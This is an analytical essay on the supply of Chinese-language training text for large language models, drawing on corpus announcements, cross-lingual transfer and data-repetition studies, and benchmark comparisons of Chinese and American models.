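Government bodies are better placed than researchers to add text that the open web lacks. One collection from such bodies, the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, reached version 4.0 in September 2026. It is separate from BAAI's similarly named CCI4.0, which dates from 2025. In the introduction to his translation of the announcement, *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, Cowhig (2026) says that the corpus presumably adds books, magazine articles and government documents. He thinks that ideologically suspect material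 "may be filtered out", which is more cautious than his title.

Research corpora also exclude text on political grounds. The human judges of ChineseWebText were told to reject texts with politically sensitive statements, and its list of sensitive words covered religion as well as pornography and gambling. The word list removed about 7% of the text that reached that step, so its political entries can't have removed much text. The loss could still matter a great deal for a model that has to answer questions about modern Chinese history.

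In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched AoCang, a corpus of specialist text that draws on research papers, patents, scientific books and scientific data. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Releases sci-tech Corpus AoCang* (2026) describes one national database and seven specialised ones. Nearly 100 research institutions helped to build the corpus, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Qu Jiansheng, director of the academy's National Science Library, said it could fill gaps in models' specialist knowledge and correct errors in their reasoning.

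Xinhua does not report the collection's size, but even a very large scholarly collection would add little to the total. Ten million papers of 8,000 characters and a million books of 200,000 characters would make about 190 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of the central estimate for all Chinese text. They would be useful for covering subjects that web pages treat badly. Some of the text may be in English, since Chinese scientists publish much of their work in English.

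Local governments are moving more slowly. According to the English abstract of *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), Wang, He and Zheng's study of Chinese local authorities, the whole effort to build and open public corpora is still in an initial, exploratory stage.

The National Data Administration, the agency responsible for data policy, counts 120,000 datasets totaling 1,565 petabytes. The average is 13 terabytes per dataset, two and a half times the size of the entire Chinese part of CCI4.0. The agency also has a plan for datasets that runs to 2028.

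Very little of the 1,565 petabytes can be Chinese text, because the central estimate of 14 trillion tokens takes up only about 63 terabytes, roughly 1/25,000 of that volume. Much of the volume is industrial and scientific data, and images and instrument readings take far more space than text. An hour of high-definition video can take as much space as several thousand Chinese novels. The count would help measure the supply for language models only if the agency reported how many tokens of text the datasets hold and who may use them.

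Open corpora do little to support the analysts' view that China can win more easily in language data than in chips. Foreign developers can download CCI3.0-HQ, ChineseWebText and the OpenCSG corpus as easily as Chinese ones can, and HPLT, a European project, has gathered more Chinese web text than any of them. Any Chinese lead in language data will probably come from journals, books, records and app content that only Chinese developers can use.

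## The case that the shortage does not hold Chinese models back

Much of what a model must learn to work well in Chinese may not have to come from Chinese text. A proof or a sorting algorithm is the same in any language. A model that has learned to reason from English and code might need only enough Chinese to understand the question and write the answer. Its developer could also train it on the best Chinese text several times. This argument assumes that training on English helps a Chinese model and that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. The evidence for the second assumption is much stronger.

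### What Chinese developers train on

DeepSeek trained its first language model on Chinese and English. It trained the second on 8.1 trillion tokens and reported about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. Chinese therefore made up at most 53% of the text, or 4.3 trillion tokens, and less if DeepSeek counted code separately. For the third model, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code and more languages, but did not publish the Chinese share. In 2025, Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, also without a breakdown by language.

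Official figures for the Chinese share of training data are much higher. In December 2025 Huanqiu carried a People's Daily article saying that Chinese makes up over 60% of the training data for most domestic models, and 80% for some. GMT8 Press' *The proportion of Chinese data used for training AI models* (2025) had given the same figures in August and linked them to Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, though it calls his agency the National Bureau of Statistics.

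The People's Daily article gives no unit, source or training stage for the 60%. "Most models" presumably counts each model once, so a small customer-service model would count as much as one of DeepSeek's. The figure may also include the labelled examples that developers use after pretraining, which would be mostly in Chinese for a company serving Chinese customers.

The largest models probably were not pretrained on 60% Chinese text. At that share, Qwen3 would have needed about 22 trillion Chinese tokens, but the central estimate for the whole stock is 14 trillion. Alibaba could have made up the difference with repeated and synthetic text, but a lower Chinese share is a simpler explanation.

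The same article treats the rise in China's daily token use, from 100 billion in early 2024 to over 40 trillion in September 2025, as a sign that Chinese data is accumulating. But these figures count the tokens that models process when people use them, not the text that developers can train on.

Meng Qingguo, a professor at Tsinghua, argues in the article for a higher share of Chinese in training data, partly on security grounds. He worries that a model with little Chinese data is vulnerable to licensing restrictions and late updates. He also notes that most frontier research papers and industry standards are in English. Meng presents this as a risk of dependence, but it is also a good reason for a Chinese developer to train on a lot of English.

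### A test of a mostly Chinese mix

Du, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese Tiny LLM*, tried the opposite approach. They trained CT-LLM, a model with 2 billion parameters, on text that was about two-thirds Chinese, with 840 billion tokens of Chinese, 315 billion of English and 99 billion of code. The table compares it with three models of similar size, one from Alibaba (Qwen1.5) and two from American companies. Besides C-Eval and CMMLU, the table includes two tests in English, MMLU, which is similar to them, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

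| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-LLM | 36.8 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 59.4 | 57.1 | 47.1 | 35.1 |
| Gemma-2b (Google) | 31.3 | 31.1 | 41.8 | 22.1 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 31.5 | 32.2 | 57.6 | 61.4 |

CT-LLM beat the American models on the Chinese tests by only four to six points and lost to Qwen by more than 20. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the language mix, but it shows that training on a lot of Chinese text was far from enough to make a good Chinese model.

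Du and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade how chat-tuned versions of the models answered difficult Chinese tasks. They write that CT-LLM "excels in social understanding and writing", but it scored 5.00 and 4.55 in those categories, while Qwen scored 8.10 and 7.64.

CT-LLM's intermediate results suggest that the amount of training matters a lot. Its C-Eval score was still 23.7, no better than guessing, after 307 billion tokens, roughly 200 billion of them Chinese if the mix stayed constant. The score reached 36.1 only after about 900 billion tokens.

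### How much English helps with Chinese

Cross-lingual transfer is the improvement in one language that comes from training on text in another. Experiments with small models mostly find little transfer between English and Chinese.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer between languages, they trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a single language. They then counted how many tokens a second model, trained half on that language and half on another, needed to predict the first language equally well. A second model that needs 84 billion tokens scores 0, because it has read as much of the first language as the single-language model. One that needs only 63 billion scores +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

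English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Longpre and colleagues use English-to-Chinese as their example of a pair in which the added language interferes. Longer training made little difference to the score, but it was closer to zero in larger models. If that trend continues, the interference may be negligible in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, got a similar result with a different measure. They trained 39 models of 1 billion parameters and compared models that had read equal amounts of the target language, with and without English alongside it. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese. The harm was small. Averaged over the four languages, the prediction error rose by about half a percent.

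One possible explanation was that the models' vocabularies split Chinese and Arabic into too many tokens. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with four vocabularies, some of them much fairer to these languages, and the ranking of the languages stayed the same. However, they trained each configuration only once and at only one size.

Both experiments measure how well a model predicts Chinese text, and a model could get slightly worse at that while getting better at solving problems in Chinese. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) instead reports benchmark scores, for models of 3 billion parameters. When the total amount of text was fixed, raising the English share to half or more did not hurt performance in the other languages, even though the models saw less text in them. When the amount of text in the other languages was fixed, adding English had a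 negligible effect on their scores. These scores are averages over many languages, so the results for Chinese could differ.

Longpre and colleagues also estimate that, in general, a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep performance steady in each one with 32% less text per language, provided that the model is 1.4 times as large.

Better English text may not help Chinese much. *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2024) tested models trained on about 250 million tokens of a target language, repeated to fill 5% of the training, with English for the rest. Replacing ordinary English web text with a collection filtered for educational value improved results in German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, Chinese worked better than English as the other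 training language.

Results in the target language also levelled off unless the researchers added more text in that language. This is a concern for languages with very little text, but the open Chinese corpora probably hold at least a trillion tokens, 4,000 times as many as 250 million.

### Using good text more than once

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models repeatedly on the same English text and fitted a formula for how much the repeats are worth:

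$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the amount of new text that would have had the same effect. The constant R*, about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A trillion tokens read four times (R = 3) count as about 3.7 trillion new tokens, so the three repeats are worth only about 9% less than new text. Sixteen passes count as about 10.5 trillion, and the total never exceeds 16 trillion, however many passes are made.

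Longpre and colleagues use the same formula with the constant written as 1/λ. It predicts the results of their largest single-language models better than a standard formula that ignores repetition. However, they fitted the constant to their own experiments, so this supports the shape of the curve more than the figure of 15. Muennighoff and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters, and much larger models, which memorise text more easily, may benefit less from repeated text.

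Later work supports repeating good text rather than adding worse text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered collection could train a better model than one pass over the source collection, which was ten times larger. A developer who has CCI3.0-HQ and wants several trillion Chinese tokens faces a similar choice, although the experiments used English.

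Training on rephrased versions of a text can work better than repeating the original. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that a model trained for ten passes over a set of encyclopedia text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 28.9% when trained for one pass over ten rephrased versions.

By this formula, a shortage of general Chinese text is unlikely. A trillion good tokens read five times count as about 4.5 trillion, slightly more than the most Chinese text DeepSeek can have used for its second model. Companies that have text beyond the open corpora would need fewer passes. Newer models may use more Chinese than that, but a total of 14.8 trillion tokens could also include a lot of English and code.

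### Knowledge that does not carry over

Repeating text can't supply a fact missing from the corpus. Experiments also suggest that a model often fails to use in one language a fact it learned in another, which is the best reply to the claim that English can substitute for Chinese.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each fact into the training text between 0 and 1,000 times in each of two languages, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. This let them calculate how much training on a fact in the other language helped, compared with training on it in the language of the question.

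In the small models, a mention in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question for English and Arabic, and 1.9% as much for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

Gaber and colleagues did not test any language pair that includes Chinese, but their explanation should apply to Chinese. They trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that they shared no tokens, and the model could not use facts from one copy in the other. English and Chinese text share few tokens apart from numbers, punctuation and foreign names.

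The problem is probably less severe with real training text, because it contains translations and pages that mix languages. A model that reasons before answering could also recall a fact in English and then translate it, but models could not do this in these multiple-choice tests.

Von Rad and colleagues looked for the same separation inside their models. They took facts that a model knew in two languages, found the 100 internal units that contributed most to recalling each fact in one language, and switched them off. This also damaged recall in the other language, but generally much less than in the first. The models shared less between English and Chinese or Arabic than between English and French or German.

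Larger models also have this problem. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman et al., 2025) tested leading models on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, including Chinese. The models often could not answer questions in other languages that they could answer in the original one.

Developers may be able to reduce the barrier. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English equivalents before training, which raised the value of a fact in the other language from 0.9% to 12.6%. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that swapping words in the text of the better-supplied language improved results in the other and made training up to twice as fast. But when Gaber and colleagues swapped only some of the words, the value rose to 2.2% at most. The two groups measured different things, and scores on ordinary benchmarks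 may improve for reasons other than the transfer of facts.

Values may depend on the language of the training text too. Du and colleagues gave CT-LLM and other small models a political questionnaire. CT-LLM's answers put more weight on the community, while those of two models trained on more Western text put more weight on the individual. This gives some support to Li and colleagues' warning about Western values. But it is only one questionnaire, and developers can change such answers in later training.

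If Chinese knowledge has to come from Chinese text, a comparison that DeepSeek published with its third model in December 2024 suggests that Chinese developers were fairly well supplied with such text. On Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, the model answered 64.8% correctly, against 59.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SimpleQA, a similar English test with different questions, DeepSeek's model came last of the three, with 24.9% against 38.2% for GPT-4o and 28.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

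DeepSeek attributed the contrast to devoting more of its training tokens to Chinese knowledge. So Chinese text mattered, and DeepSeek had enough of it to overtake two American rivals without owning a social network. ByteDance's Doubao had scored 61.9% when the test's creators evaluated it a month earlier, so owning Douyin gave ByteDance no obvious advantage on these questions. However, short factual questions are a narrow test, and a model that answers them well could still give poor advice on a contract dispute in a Chinese county court.

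### Where Chinese models stand

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models (those anyone can download) on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published that month. A severe shortage of text ought to have made this difficult. But the comparison leaves out the strongest competitors, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. A general index is also weak evidence of how well a model handles Chinese law or medicine, where a shortage should do the most damage.

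Better training techniques could account for some of Kimi's standing, since they can make up for worse text. Chinese developers may also have trained on answers written by American models. That would support the view that the shortage does not hold their models back, because the answers would have substituted for scarce text, but it would also leave Chinese companies dependent on their competitors.

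Limited access to advanced chips would hold Chinese models back even if good Chinese text were unlimited, so scarce text need not account for the whole remaining gap with the leading American models. But the harm from scarce text could be larger than that gap if something else, such as training on American models' answers, is offsetting it.
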